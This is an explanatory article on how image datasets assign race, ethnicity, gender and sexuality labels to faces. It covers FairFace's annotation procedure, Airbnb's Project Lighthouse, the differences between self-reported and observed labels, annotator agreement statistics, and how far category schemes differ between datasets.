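# Race, ethnicity, gender and sexuality as labels in image datasets

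## What a demographic label on an image records

An image dataset is a collection of pictures that researchers or companies assemble to train or test software, or to study the pictures themselves. Many datasets include demographic labels, which are short entries like "Southeast Asian", "female" or "gay" that sort the people shown by race, ethnicity, gender or sexuality. Developers use the labels to train classifiers, which are models that predict the label of a new image. Auditors use them to check whether a system works worse for some groups than others (a bias audit), and scholars of film, advertising and news use them to count how often each group appears.

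Someone draws up a dataset's category scheme, the fixed list of labels it allows, and then a person or a classifier picks a label from it for each face. The word "Black" in a data file can have several meanings, and one can be true of the woman in the picture when the others are false. It might mean that she ticked that box on a form, that two out of three online workers thought she looked Black, or that she is an actress playing a character the script describes as Black.

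### One photograph, from upload to data

Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) described in *FairFace* how they built a dataset of 108,501 labelled faces. Software detected faces at least 50 pixels wide and 50 high in a large public collection of photographs that people had uploaded to the picture-sharing site Flickr under licences that permit reuse. Whether a face entered the dataset depended partly on where the photograph came from. They first labelled 7,125 randomly sampled faces and used them to estimate the racial make-up of each country's pictures. They then adjusted how many images they drew from each country so that white faces would not dominate, and stopped sampling from the United States and Europe once they had enough white faces from there.

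FairFace started from the US Census Bureau's groups. It treated Latino as a race because it "can be judged from the facial appearance", and it separated Middle Eastern, East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian faces because these "look clearly distinct". It dropped the categories for Native Americans, Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders after finding very few examples. The seven remaining categories were White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino, so there is no correct label for a Samoan person.

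Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then judged the race, gender and age group of the face. If at least two agreed, their answer became the "ground truth", the label that developers treat as correct when they train or score a model. If all three differed, three new workers judged the image, and the researchers discarded it if they could not agree either. The researchers also trained a model on the first round of labels, ran it on the whole dataset and rechecked by hand every image where its prediction differed from the workers' label. This procedure removes many careless errors, but it also removes the faces that strangers find hardest to classify, and it does not recheck faces that the workers and the model misclassified in the same way.

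A demographic label is a word stored in a file next to an image. For FairFace, Kärkkäinen and Joo trained classifiers on such labels and scored them by how often they reproduced the label. Nobody consulted the people in the photographs at any step. In *Data and its (dis)contents*, Paullada, Raji and colleagues (2021) prefer the term "target labels" because models learn to reproduce these labels, which are "neither objective nor necessarily representative of reality". FairFace does at least document its procedure. In *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity*, Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues (2020) surveyed 92 face databases and found that most do not explain how annotators assigned race or gender.

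A label can also be used to compile statistics without training a model. The rental company Airbnb does this in Project Lighthouse, which it began in 2020. *Measuring Data Quality for Project Lighthouse* (Bloomston, Burke and colleagues, 2025) describes the programme as still running. *Measuring discrepancies in Airbnb guest acceptance rates using anonymized demographic data* (Basu, Berman and colleagues, 2022) explains how it works. Airbnb counts how often hosts accepted and rejected each US guest. An outside research partner receives pairs of profile photos and first names and assigns each pair a perceived race. Airbnb receives the labels attached only to anonymised counts, so that its staff cannot look up an individual guest's race.

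Anonymising the data makes small effects harder to detect. Airbnb requires every record to look the same as several others, so the system averages some guests' counts and deletes the records of guests who stand out, such as one with eleven acceptances in a group where the rest have one or two. Basu and colleagues calculated that this raises the smallest effect they can detect by up to 20 percent, which a larger sample can offset. Fortune's *Airbnb discrimination study finds evidence of racial bias* (2022) reports that, in a random sample of 750,000 reservation requests from 2021, 91.4 percent succeeded for guests whom the labellers perceived as Black, 93.4 percent for Latino and Asian guests, and 94.1 percent for white guests.

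### The identity terms, and what a picture can show

Datasets use "race" and "ethnicity" loosely, often as synonyms. *Rethinking Race and Ethnicity in Biomedical Research* (National Academies, 2025) defines race as a sociopolitical construct, devised by people to describe and rank one another, whose boundaries vary with history, politics and place. By its definition, ethnicity describes people from a similar national or regional background who share cultural, historical and social experiences. Ancestry is a person's descent or lineage.

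A picture shows skin, hair and features, but not race in the committee's sense, because the viewer supplies the category. People in some countries rely more on skin colour than people in others when they decide someone's race. A picture may contain clues to ethnicity, such as dress, but these do not establish a shared history. Kärkkäinen and Joo noted that Asian immigrants in Latin America can be ethnically Latino, yet they made Latino one of seven races to be judged from the face. A worker who saw such an immigrant would very likely have chosen "East Asian".

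Even a correct race or ethnicity label is a poor guide to a person's ancestry. The National Academies' 2025 report illustrates this with a large US study of Hispanic and Latino health, in which researchers estimated more African ancestry among Dominican and Puerto Rican participants and more Indigenous American ancestry among Central Americans. All of these participants fall under one heading on a US form.

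The National Academies' *Measuring Sex, Gender Identity, and Sexual Orientation* (2022) provides definitions for sex, gender and sexuality. Sex refers to a cluster of bodily traits: genitalia, secondary sex characteristics, gonads, chromosomes and hormones. A person's traits may not all be typically male or all typically female, and an estimated 1.7 percent of people have an intersex trait. Gender identity is part of a person's sense of who they are. Gender expression, which image researchers often call gender presentation, is how a person signals gender to others through behaviour and appearance, including hair and clothes. A transgender person is someone whose gender identity differs from the sex they were assigned at birth.

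An ordinary photograph clearly shows how a person presents and may show a few secondary sex characteristics, such as a beard, but it doesn't show gender identity. The label "female" in a face dataset is usually someone's judgment, based on both presentation and facial traits, though the label could equally refer to sex or gender identity.

Sexual orientation covers attraction, identity and behaviour, and the panel stressed that these may not match. For example, a woman may be attracted to men and identify as lesbian. A portrait shows none of the three, and a snapshot of two men kissing shows only a moment of behaviour, so a viewer can only guess at the men's attraction and identity.

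### Self-reported, observed and portrayed labels

Little of a person's race, ethnicity, gender or sexuality is visible in an image, so it matters who supplied the label. A self-reported label comes from the pictured person. An observed label is assigned by an onlooker from the picture; datasets also call it "perceived" or "apparent", and both FairFace and Project Lighthouse use labels of this kind. A portrayed label describes how a work presents a character, regardless of who plays the part. For a film still of a Korean American actor playing a Japanese officer, the self-reported label might be "Korean American", the observed label "East Asian" and the portrayed label "Japanese", and all three would be correct. Portrayed labels can also record traits that a portrait doesn't show, because a script can state that a character is gay.

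The contrast between self-report and observation is too coarse for race. The sociologist Wendy Roth argued that people use the word "race" for several distinct but correlated variables, and that which one a study uses can change what it finds about inequality. Roth (2016), in *The multiple dimensions of race*, separates racial identity, self-classification, observed race, reflected race, phenotype and ancestry. For one of her interviewees, a New York restaurant worker she calls Salvador, nearly every one has a different value. The last column here comes from her description of him, as quoted by Smith, Martinez and colleagues in *Beyond the Boxes, Part 3*.

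| Dimension | What it records | Usual measurement | Salvador |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racial identity | The person's own description, in free words | Open question | Puerto Rican |
| Self-classification | The box the person ticks on a fixed list | Closed question, as on a census | White |
| Observed race | What others take the person to be | An interviewer's or annotator's judgement | Black, to some Americans |
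| Reflected race | What the person thinks others take them to be | "What race do most people think you are?" | Hispanic |
| Phenotype | Physical appearance | Skin colour, hair, eyes, nose, lips | Dark skin, Indigenous features |
| Ancestry | Descent | Family history or genetic tests | Mixed |

Salvador ticked "White" because the form offered nothing that fitted him, and in Puerto Rico his mixed ancestry let him count himself as closer to white than to Black. Science News' *To fight discrimination, the U.S. census needs a different race question* explains that Puerto Ricans have words for people in between, such as *trigueño*, that US forms lack.

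*Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2020) applies Roth's scheme to machine learning but leaves out ancestry, citing geneticists and sociologists who object to using "race" for genetic descent. It keeps the division of observed race into appearance-based judgements, which rely on looks alone, and interaction-based ones, which also draw on language, accent or surname. Salvador expects people to take him for Hispanic because of his accent and name, but an annotator who has only his photograph knows neither. Airbnb's research partner sees first names as well as faces, so its judgements fall somewhere between the two types.

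Hanna and colleagues add that observed race and phenotype are in a sense the same for a computer vision system, since it has access only to physical appearance. That is true of its input, but the labels it learns from come from people, so a race classifier predicts the category its annotators would have chosen for a face like the one it is given.

*An Outside View* (Porter, Liebler and Noon, 2016) linked US census records from 2000 and 2010 and compared what proxies such as neighbours had reported about people's race and Hispanic origin with what the household itself had answered. The two matched in 90 percent of 3.7 million cases. For most Americans, then, a dataset would hold the same label whether it came from an observer or from the person, but for a sizeable minority the two would differ. The mismatch is probably higher than 10 percent for labels based on photographs, because a neighbour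 often knows much more about a person than an image shows.

### Matching the label to the question

Observed race suits studies of how strangers treat people. Basu and colleagues chose it for Airbnb because discrimination generally follows from one person's perception of another. A host who turns down a guest is reacting to an impression and doesn't know how the guest identifies. A finding by the sociologists Andrew Penner and Aliya Saperstein, described in the National Academies' 2025 report, supports this reasoning. They compared two groups of young US adults with no arrest record. People who did not identify as Black but were perceived as Black by a survey interviewer were three times as likely to be arrested later as people who identified as Black but were not perceived that way. The interviewers' perceptions were only a proxy for those of the police, but they predicted arrests better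 than people's own answers did.

An observed label is likewise only as good as the match between the annotator's perception and that of the people whose conduct is under study. To reduce bias, Airbnb now shows hosts a guest's profile photo only after a booking is confirmed, but its research partner labels guests from photo and name together. Some hosts may therefore have had no impression of the race of a guest labeled "Black" when they decided on the booking. The comparison still measures whether outcomes differ between the groups, but it measures how hosts respond to race less accurately.

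Self-report suits a study of who was included. A laboratory's count of the Latino or nonbinary people who took part in its data collection is a claim about the participants' own membership, which a stranger's guess cannot establish. Hanna and colleagues likewise pair self-classification with population statistics, and open-ended identity with voting, social networks and political mobilisation. Self-report is weaker evidence of discrimination. If someone who looks white takes a DNA test and starts ticking "American Indian" on the census, that answer does not show how employers or landlords treat them. The United States moved its census from enumerators' observation to self-report from 1960 onward, in the same period that it began using the figures to detect discrimination.

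Other research questions need other labels. A test of whether an optical sensor works on dark skin needs a measurement of skin color, since race is only a rough proxy for it. A study of the stories films tell needs labels for the characters as portrayed, while a study of which actors get hired needs the actors' own labels. Readers often can't check whether a study's labels suit its question. Smith and colleagues found that the vast majority of the population health studies they examined did not give enough information to tell how race was measured.

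### Agreement between annotators

With observed labels there is usually no outside answer to check against, so researchers check annotators against one another. The simplest figure is raw agreement, the share of images to which two annotators give the same label. It flatters them when one label is very common, because two people who both answer "white" nearly every time will agree often without looking closely. Kappa (κ) corrects for this:

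κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement two annotators would reach if each kept their own overall mix of labels but assigned them at random. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (2017) gives a common reading, in which values above 0.6 are high agreement and values below 0.4 are discordance.

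Suppose two annotators label 100 faces as A or B. They agree on A for 90 faces and split the other 10 evenly.

| | Second annotator: A | Second annotator: B |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator: A | 90 | 5 |
| First annotator: B | 5 | 0 |

Raw agreement is 0.90. Each annotator used A for 95 faces and B for 5, so by chance both would choose A with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025 and B with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.905. That gives κ = (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05, which means the annotators agreed slightly less often than expected by chance.

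If the faces instead divide evenly, with 45 agreed As, 45 agreed Bs and the same 10 disagreements, raw agreement is still 0.90, but chance agreement falls to 0.50 and κ rises to 0.80. *Effect of "Prevalence" on Kappa* uses the term "base rate problem" for the drop in κ as labels become less balanced while raw agreement stays constant. A low κ from a collection of mostly white faces may therefore reflect the make-up of the collection as much as the annotators, and κ values are hard to compare between datasets with different make-ups.

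The negative figure does reflect a real problem, however, because the two annotators never agreed on a B. The data therefore give no reason to trust either of them on the rare label. In a demographic dataset, that label is often for the minority group the study is about. The full table shows this problem, but neither 0.90 nor −0.05 does alone.

A high κ also does not make a label right for every purpose. If all the annotators marked Salvador's photograph "Black", they would agree perfectly, but their label would not match the box he ticked.

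## How datasets choose and document their categories

An annotator labeling Salvador's photograph can choose only from labels that someone else wrote beforehand. Dataset makers rarely base these labels on the people in their pictures, and usually borrow an existing list or write down the groups that seem obvious to them.

### Where the lists come from

Many lists of racial categories derive from the US census. Kärkkäinen and Joo edited the census groups to get FairFace's seven. Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, describe a shorter list that is now nearly standard in datasets for testing fairness: East Asian, South Asian, White and Black. They trace it partly to the census and partly to a belief that these groups look distinct.

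10K US Adult Faces, a set of portraits for research on what makes faces memorable, takes its categories from demographic surveys that Mechanical Turk workers had filled in about themselves, according to Scheuerman and colleagues. Twelve workers then labeled each face using these categories, which were meant for self-description.

Other makers take their categories from earlier work. *Surgeons Are Indian Males and Speech Therapists Are White Females* (2025), an audit of how AI models portray health workers, uses FairFace for its balance and its finer division of Asian groups. The Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, a set of politicians' portraits for testing gender classifiers, uses only "male" and "female" because the systems and benchmarks under test did. This is reasonable in an audit, since a product that outputs two labels can only be scored against two, but the audit then cannot count errors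 on anyone the two labels leave out.

Datasets of celebrities can draw on facts already recorded about them. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *MS-Celeb-1M*, ranked the people in Freebase, a public database of facts, by how often they appeared on the web and kept the top million. They charted the celebrities' professions, nationalities, ages and genders. They wrote one sentence on race, saying that they covered "all the major races in the world (Caucasian, Mongoloid, and Negroid)", which is the vocabulary of nineteenth-century race science. Scheuerman and colleagues found that vocabulary in no other face database. Guo and colleagues also held that the size of the list guaranteed its diversity, but size can't guarantee diversity when people are chosen by their fame on the web. Kärkkäinen and Joo measured the racial make-up of existing face datasets and found most of them skewed towards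 white faces, especially those built from celebrities and politicians.

ImageNet, the collection behind much of modern image recognition, took its labels from WordNet, an electronic dictionary that groups synonyms. One group put "Black person" together with several obsolete and insulting terms, and nobody had considered what images a search for "Black person" would return when choosing it as a label. Monea (2019), in *Race and Computer Vision*, found that 79 of the 1,286 images still online under that label showed people in blackface, all but one of them dressed as Zwarte Piet, a figure in Dutch Christmas parades.

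Some category lists seem to reflect only their makers' surroundings. The Radboud Faces Database sorts people into "Caucasian" and "Moroccan". Radboud is a university in the Netherlands, which has a large Moroccan minority, so the pair makes sense locally but is little use for comparing results with another country's data. PubFig, a set of public figures' faces, has the gender labels "male" and "attractive woman", but no "female" or "attractive man".

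The category lists below have little in common. *Deep Face Recognition* (2018) gives the groups in RFW, a face recognition benchmark. Two newer lists come from *Multi-Task Faces (MTF) Data Set* (2023) and *Investigating Bias and Fairness in Appearance-based Gaze Estimation* (2026), a study of software that estimates where people are looking.

| Dataset | Labels for race or ethnicity | Examples of people with no clear label |
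|---|---|---|
| Radboud Faces | Caucasian, Moroccan | Black and East Asian people |
| PubFig | White, Asian, Black, Indian | Middle Eastern people, Indigenous Americans |
| 10K US Adult Faces | White, Black, Hispanic, East Asian, South Asian, Middle Eastern, other | Indigenous Americans, except as "other" |
| MS-Celeb-1M (description only) | Caucasian, Mongoloid, Negroid | Multiracial people |
| RFW | Caucasian, Indian, Asian, African | Indigenous Americans |
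| FairFace | White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern, Latino | Pacific Islanders, Native Americans |
| Multi-Task Faces | Asian (Chinese/Korean), Asian (Indian), Black, White | Southeast Asian and Middle Eastern people |
| Gaze study | Caucasian, Asian, Afro-American, Unsure | Latino and Middle Eastern people |

Several of these lists mix different kinds of category. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), which adds machine-assigned labels to people in a huge collection of web images, acknowledges that its own scheme mixes skin colour ("Black" and "White"), geography ("East Asian" and "Middle Eastern") and ethnicity ("Hispanic"). One person can therefore fit two labels at once.

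### What the makers write down

The 2020 survey by Scheuerman and colleagues is the fullest count of how face databases explain their choice of categories. The researchers searched two large computing libraries for papers on facial analysis and found 16,505 after removing duplicates. Filtering by the papers' own keywords left 781, of which 277 dated from 2014 to 2019. These papers mentioned 160 databases. The researchers excluded video and other media, pictures without people and databases without documentation, and merged most versions of the same database, which left 92.

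Of the 92 databases, 34 had no information on race or gender, 25 had only a summary for the whole collection, such as "56% female", and 33 labelled individual images. The researchers also recorded whether the makers of each database gave a source for their definitions and whether they explained how annotators had assigned the labels.

| Among the 33 databases that labelled individual images | Race | Gender |
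|---|---|---|
| Labelled the attribute | 15 | 33 |
| Described how annotators assigned it | 6 | 4 |
| Also gave a source for the definition | 3 | 2 |

Of the 33 databases, 29 did not explain their gender labels, even though "some form of explanation" was enough to count as a description. Dataset makers explained race labels more often, perhaps because they could see that other datasets divided race differently. Nearly all of them used the same two genders, so they may have seen nothing to explain.

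The survey covers databases that researchers used or mentioned between 2014 and 2019, some of them much older (FERET dates from 1993), so it is weak evidence about datasets made since 2019. Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature*, read 60 papers from the 2018 to 2020 meetings of a leading conference on fairness in computing. Few papers described their choice of racial categories, fewer justified it, and some switched between notions of race within a single analysis. Researchers at this conference study discrimination, so inattention to the topic can't be the whole explanation. *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) lists the attributes that fairness datasets include and finds that researchers study gender most and skin tone less. Neither of these later surveys repeats the 2020 count for newer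 image databases.

Some recent dataset makers disclose more about the limits of their categories. *Fairness is in the details* (2025), an audit of face datasets, states that its three annotators sorted everyone into men and women and that this leaves out transgender and bigender people. The paper describes the audit as an initial study and leaves a better scheme to future work. People who use such a dataset know what is wrong with its labels but have no others to work with.

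### People whom the list does not fit

Nearly all these schemes allow only one label per face. Khan and Fu argue that such a scheme cannot represent a multiracial person, however many categories it has, because it requires choosing one. The US census has let people report more than one race since 2000, but datasets that borrow its category names often omit this option.

*Open-Source Periorbital Segmentation Dataset for Ophthalmic Applications* (2024) gives counts by self-reported race for the Chicago Face Database. Of its 827 people, 88 are "Mixed", more than a tenth. That share depends on whom the makers recruited, so it doesn't show how common mixed-race people are in a population. Under FairFace's majority vote, each of those 88 faces would have been given a single race or dropped from the data. "Mixed" is better than either outcome, though it still puts someone with Black and white parents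 in the same group as someone with Asian and Latino parents.

A category can also hide a smaller group inside a larger one. Mickel (2024), in *Racial/Ethnic Categories in AI and Algorithmic Fairness*, points out that US practice counts people of Middle Eastern and North African descent as white, although many do not see themselves that way. If a face recognition system fails more often for them, an audit with only a "White" label averages those errors into the results for a much larger group. Treating Latino as a race creates a similar problem, because a Black Latino man may be labeled either Black or Latino, and an auditor cannot tell whether the system works worse for Black Latinos than for lighter-skinned Latinos.

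Even apparently straightforward groups have unclear boundaries. Khan and Fu give the example of the label "Indian". If it means the country, it follows borders drawn in a colonial partition. If it means South Asia, it should include people in north-east India, some of whom an annotator would call East Asian based on their appearance. The label works only for people who come from the region and look the way annotators expect.

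Dataset makers sometimes add a residual category. Scheuerman and colleagues found "other" in three databases, but its meaning varies. In 10K US Adult Faces, it covers people outside the six named groups. MORPH's makers, who built their database from photographs in public records, also used it for people whose race they found hard to guess, including some of mixed race. In the gaze study, a model trained on FairFace predicted each subject's ethnicity and a human annotator checked the prediction. Subjects were labelled "Unsure" when the annotator could not tell whether the model was right.

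A residual label such as "other" can include people from a group too small to list, people who belong to two listed groups, and people in blurred photographs. If a classifier does badly on "other", nobody can tell from that result which of these people it fails on. Omitting the label doesn't solve the problem, because annotators must then force these people into a named group or the dataset's makers must delete their images.

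### Comparability, sample size and balance

Researchers who do justify their categories often cite earlier work, because using the same groups lets them compare error rates across studies. This works only if each category name refers to the same people in every dataset, and Khan and Fu found that datasets with matching category names apply them to substantially different faces. Comparison also pushes researchers towards the coarsest categories in use. When Kärkkäinen and Joo tested their model on other datasets, they had to merge FairFace's finer groups to match the categories in those datasets.

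Sample size is a better reason, up to a point. Suppose an auditor has 20 faces from a group and a system gets two of them wrong. The error rate is 10 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 32 percent. With 2,000 faces and 200 errors, the interval narrows to roughly 9 to 11 percent. Twenty faces are too few to show whether the system has a higher error rate for that group than for others.

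That justifies withholding a result for the group but not removing the label, since a later researcher could have added more faces under it. Kärkkäinen and Joo might have used their country-by-country sampling to look for more Pacific Islanders and Native Americans instead of dropping them. They wrote that leaving Southeast Asian and Middle Eastern people out of datasets was "a strong form of discrimination". They were referring to "major" groups, but the same objection could also apply to the smaller groups they dropped.

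*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* defends its two gender labels partly by noting that annotators of an earlier dataset, FACET, marked fewer than 1 percent of people as nonbinary. This argument from sample size is circular. As the paper itself says, annotators working from photographs have few or no cues to go on, so the low count shows how seldom they used the label, not how many nonbinary people were in the pictures.

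Balancing a dataset across groups is the practice with the strongest evidence. Kärkkäinen and Joo tested gender classifiers on tweets, news photographs and protest images that were not in any of their training data. The accuracy of the classifier trained on FairFace differed by less than 1 percentage point between men and women, and between white and non-white faces. One trained on LFWA+, an older and mostly white dataset, had a gender gap of 32 points. FairFace's advantage remained when they cut its training set to 9,000 images, so size alone does not explain it. However, a dataset is balanced only over the groups it lists. One with equal numbers of "Black" and "White" faces could still have almost no East Africans, and a test scored by FairFace's seven race labels would not reveal the gap.

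Some dataset makers leave race out. *FACET* (2023) omits it on the grounds that race is not visually salient, that labelling it can worsen bias, and that misclassification distresses people. But without race labels, nobody can use a dataset's labels to look for racial disparities. RFW's four racial groups are crude, but tests using them showed that the commercial system Face++ was 93.9 percent accurate for "Caucasian" faces and 87.5 percent accurate for "African" ones. An audit without racial groups could have missed this difference.

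### The values behind the lists

In *Do Datasets Have Politics?*, Scheuerman, Denton and Hanna (2021) examined what the makers of image datasets value more generally. They coded the documentation of 113 datasets of faces, bodies, objects or scenes, published between 1994 and 2020. They concluded that the field puts efficiency before care, universality before context, an appearance of impartiality before openness about the makers' own standpoint, and work on models before work on data.

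These preferences help to explain the category lists. A short list of familiar groups is quick to apply, and many dataset makers wanted cheap, untrained annotators. One team boasted of labelling its whole dataset of outdoor scenes for less than $250. A database of facial expressions shows the wish for universality. Its makers photographed 230 people from around a university, listed four groups and wrote that "most ethnicities and races were included".

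Dataset makers who aim for impartiality treat annotators as interchangeable. Of 63 papers that used human annotators, only five reported the annotators' demographics, so readers usually can't tell whose idea of "Middle Eastern" a label reflects. Makers reported more about their equipment. For example, the documentation of one face database specifies 15 cameras and 18 flashes.

The counts are more reliable than the conclusions about values, which Scheuerman, Denton and Hanna drew partly from what papers left out. An omission may reflect a conference's page limit as much as the writers' priorities. The three researchers divided the coding among themselves, cross-checked a sample and did not calculate an agreement score. They accept that computer vision researchers might describe their own values differently.

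Mickel proposes a standard form, called CIRCSheets, on which dataset makers record why they chose their categories and how people are assigned to them. FairFace's makers could have used it to state how annotators should label a face that looked both Black and Latino, though the annotators would still have had to choose one category.

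## How annotators and classifiers assign race to a face

An annotator must judge which of FairFace's seven race labels fits a face, and things outside the face can influence that judgment.

### Clothing and setting

Freeman, Penner and colleagues (2011), in *Looking the Part*, tested whether clothes change the race that people see. They generated 16 faces by computer, morphed each one in 13 steps from typically white to typically Black, and added either business clothes or a janitor's clothes. Thirty-four undergraduates, 26 of them white, sorted the faces into "White" or "Black" as quickly and accurately as they could. Each face wore business clothes for some participants and janitor's clothes for others, so that differences between the faces could not be mistaken for an effect of the clothes.

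For a face in the middle of the scale, janitor's clothes raised the odds of the answer "Black" by about 20 percent, and by about 30 percent in a second experiment with 21 students. Participants in the first experiment called the most ambiguous face Black 60 to 70 percent of the time. From that baseline, these increases in odds amount to roughly four and six percentage points. At the two ends of the scale, facial features determined the answer and clothes made almost no difference.

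In the second experiment, the students moved a mouse from the bottom of the screen to "White" in one top corner or "Black" in the other, and the researchers recorded its path. When students answered "White" for a face in janitor's clothes, or "Black" for one in business clothes, the path curved slightly further towards the other answer. Clothes therefore had some influence even when they did not change the answer. A dataset would not show this influence because it stores only the final answer.

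Freeman and colleagues attribute the effect to social status, though they accept that stereotypes about intelligence or pay could also produce it. Their participants had only two answers to choose from and saw only computer-generated faces. Ma, Kantner and Wittenbrink (2020), in *Chicago Face Database*, cite an experiment in which people categorised real biracial faces faster than computer-generated ones, so the size of the effect may differ with photographs.

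A difference of a few percentage points in how ambiguous faces are labeled may matter little for training a classifier, but it can distort a study of representation. Suppose annotators label web photographs for both race and occupation. If a janitor's uniform makes them more likely to label a man Black, the data will contain more men labeled as Black janitors than if the annotators had judged race from the faces alone. A researcher using the data to study how the web portrays Black men would then report the annotators' stereotype as a fact about the web.

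Dataset makers can remove some of these cues. The Chicago Face Database, a set of studio portraits for psychology experiments, shows everyone in the same grey T-shirt, and cropping a web photograph to the face removes most of the clothing. When annotators see the whole picture, other details may still affect the race they assign. Khan and Fu cite research by the sociologist Edward Telles in which people used a person's level of education as a cue to race, and clothes or setting can suggest how educated someone in a photograph is.

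### The annotator's own background

Two annotators may assign different races to the same cropped face. Khan and Fu cite work by the sociologist Cynthia Feliciano and others showing that people's own racial identity affects how they classify other people. They also cite US research in which observers agreed less about faces that were neither white nor Black, and a study by Telles in Brazil in which observers classified lighter-skinned people more consistently than darker-skinned people.

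When three workers judge each face, as they did for FairFace, a majority vote corrects one worker's slip but not a tendency that all three share. Hiring more workers from the same pool makes the label more stable without making it more representative of how other people would see the face. Few dataset makers describe their annotators, so a reader usually cannot tell how serious the problem is.

Averages can also hide a split between groups of observers. Ma and colleagues describe a study whose researchers asked 26 people to sort 500 ambiguous faces as Black or white and kept the 40 with the most even splits. An even split could mean that everyone found the face hard to place, or that half the observers were sure the person was white and the other half were sure the person was Black. Researchers could later distinguish these cases if a dataset kept every vote and each annotator's self-reported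 race, but not if it kept only the winning label.

*CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), a proposal for documenting how annotators produce a dataset, reports that crowdwork platforms often present workers as interchangeable and that clients tend to select them by quality scores rather than social background. If those scores reward agreement with other workers, someone who grew up among Ethiopians and recognises them easily would lose points whenever the majority did not recognise them.

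### Faces of people who report more than one race

Researchers can use the multiracial part of the Chicago Face Database to compare observers' labels with what the pictured people said about themselves. Ma and colleagues recruited 88 people in the Los Angeles area, screened them by asking about their parents' racial backgrounds, and photographed them under standard lighting. They showed the portraits to 499 Mechanical Turk workers, 358 of them white. Each worker judged ten faces, choosing from Asian, Black, Hispanic/Latino, White, Biracial or Multiracial, and Other.

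On average, 10 percent of the workers who saw a face chose "Biracial or Multiracial", although all 88 people pictured were of mixed background. Most of them had reported some Asian and European ancestry. The most common answer was Latino, at 26 percent, followed by Black and Asian at 21 percent each and White at 19 percent. Similarly, earlier researchers had noticed that people often called an artificial blend of a Black face and a white face Hispanic, even though neither original was.

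Annotators given a "multiracial" label will therefore apply it to few multiracial people. In datasets that treat Latino as a race, as FairFace does, they will probably label some of the others "Latino", including people with no Latino background. An auditor who uses such a dataset to measure a system's error rate for Latino people will instead measure it for people who look Latino to strangers.

Faces that workers labeled multiracial more often were labeled white less often and rated as unusual more often, although both correlations were weak (−0.23 and 0.23). Ma and colleagues suggest that these faces may look unusual because multiracial people are uncommon, or because their combinations of features do not match any single race.

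These 88 people are especially hard to classify, so the result does not apply to everyone. In the US census comparison, observed and self-reported race matched for nine in ten people, but the observers often knew the person. The database's other 597 portraits show people who identify with one race. Ma and colleagues report that workers' perceptions of them varied but give no rate of agreement, so this evidence does not show how often labels assigned from photographs match self-reported race for people who identify with a single race.

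### The people who do the labelling

In experiments, participants assign race to a face by pressing one of two or six buttons. Commercial annotators work from a client's instructions, usually under time pressure, and often have to find the pictures as well as label them. For *How Data Workers Shape Datasets*, Scheuerman, Woodruff and Brubaker (2025) interviewed and observed freelance annotators and employees of outsourcing firms to study their "positionality", meaning how a person's identity and experience shape their understanding of the world.

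They found that workers' positions influenced their decisions when collecting and labelling images. Clients expected quick and objective work, but their instructions often assumed an understanding of identity that workers did not share. Where instructions ignored these differences, the data could acquire unintended social biases. The three researchers argue that such biases are more than a matter of correct and incorrect answers. Two workers can both follow the instructions carefully and still disagree about who belongs to a racial category.

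How images are collected matters as much as how they are labelled. If a client asks for photographs of "Middle Eastern" people, the worker who searches for them decides who looks Middle Eastern, and anyone she does not think to include never enters the dataset. A second annotator who checks her labels sees only the pictures she found, so the two may agree on nearly all of them.

The study proposes that clients make positions visible in data work instead of trying to remove them. That would help readers interpret a label, though a developer who needs one answer per face would still have to decide whose label to use. Interviews and observation are good at showing how people make such decisions, but they don't show how many labels in a finished dataset would be different if other people had done the work.

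Earlier fieldwork put more weight on the client's side. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020) asked who decides which classification fits an image, and at what stage. According to the Lamarr Institute's *Data Annotation for Computer Vision*, the researchers spent several weeks at two annotation companies in Argentina and Bulgaria, studying how company structures and standards shape what annotators do, as well as the annotators' own views. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *The data-production dispositif* describes related research on outsourced data work, based on interviews with workers, machine learning practitioners and company managers, and on company documents, including instructions.

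The two lines of research are compatible because the client fixes the list of labels, while the worker's own background affects how they label faces near the edge of a category, where the instructions don't settle the choice. A more varied group of annotators might label those faces differently, but they couldn't add a label that the list lacks.

### Four datasets with the same four races

If annotators set the boundaries of a racial category differently, a label such as "White" should cover somewhat different faces in different datasets. Khan and Fu tested this by training one classifier on each dataset and checking whether the classifiers assigned the same race to the same face. Each classifier could stand in for its dataset's annotators because it had learned which kinds of face received which label there.

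Khan and Fu chose FairFace, RFW, BFW and LAOFIW, four datasets that researchers use to study fairness. All four label people as Black, White, East Asian and South Asian, sometimes under slightly different names. Khan and Fu merged FairFace's East Asian and Southeast Asian groups to match the others. The datasets differ a good deal in size and in the number of pictures per person. BFW has 20,000 pictures of 800 people, and RFW has 40,573 pictures of 11,400 people. FairFace contributed 71,781 faces and LAOFIW 9,906, nearly all of different people.

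The researchers aligned every face so that the eyes were level and in the same position, and resized the images. They then trained the same type of neural network on 80 percent of each dataset and kept the rest for testing. The table shows the share of faces for which each classifier reproduced the dataset's label.

| Classifier trained on | Tested on BFW | Tested on FairFace | Tested on LAOFIW | Tested on RFW |
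|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFW | 0.903 | 0.641 | 0.714 | 0.811 |
| FairFace | 0.779 | 0.857 | 0.782 | 0.870 |
| LAOFIW | 0.830 | 0.644 | 0.809 | 0.820 |
| RFW | 0.895 | 0.748 | 0.781 | 0.930 |

The BFW classifier scored 0.903 on BFW but only 0.641 on FairFace, where it disagreed with the dataset's label for more than a third of the faces. Random guessing among four equal groups would score 0.25, so the datasets still have a lot in common.

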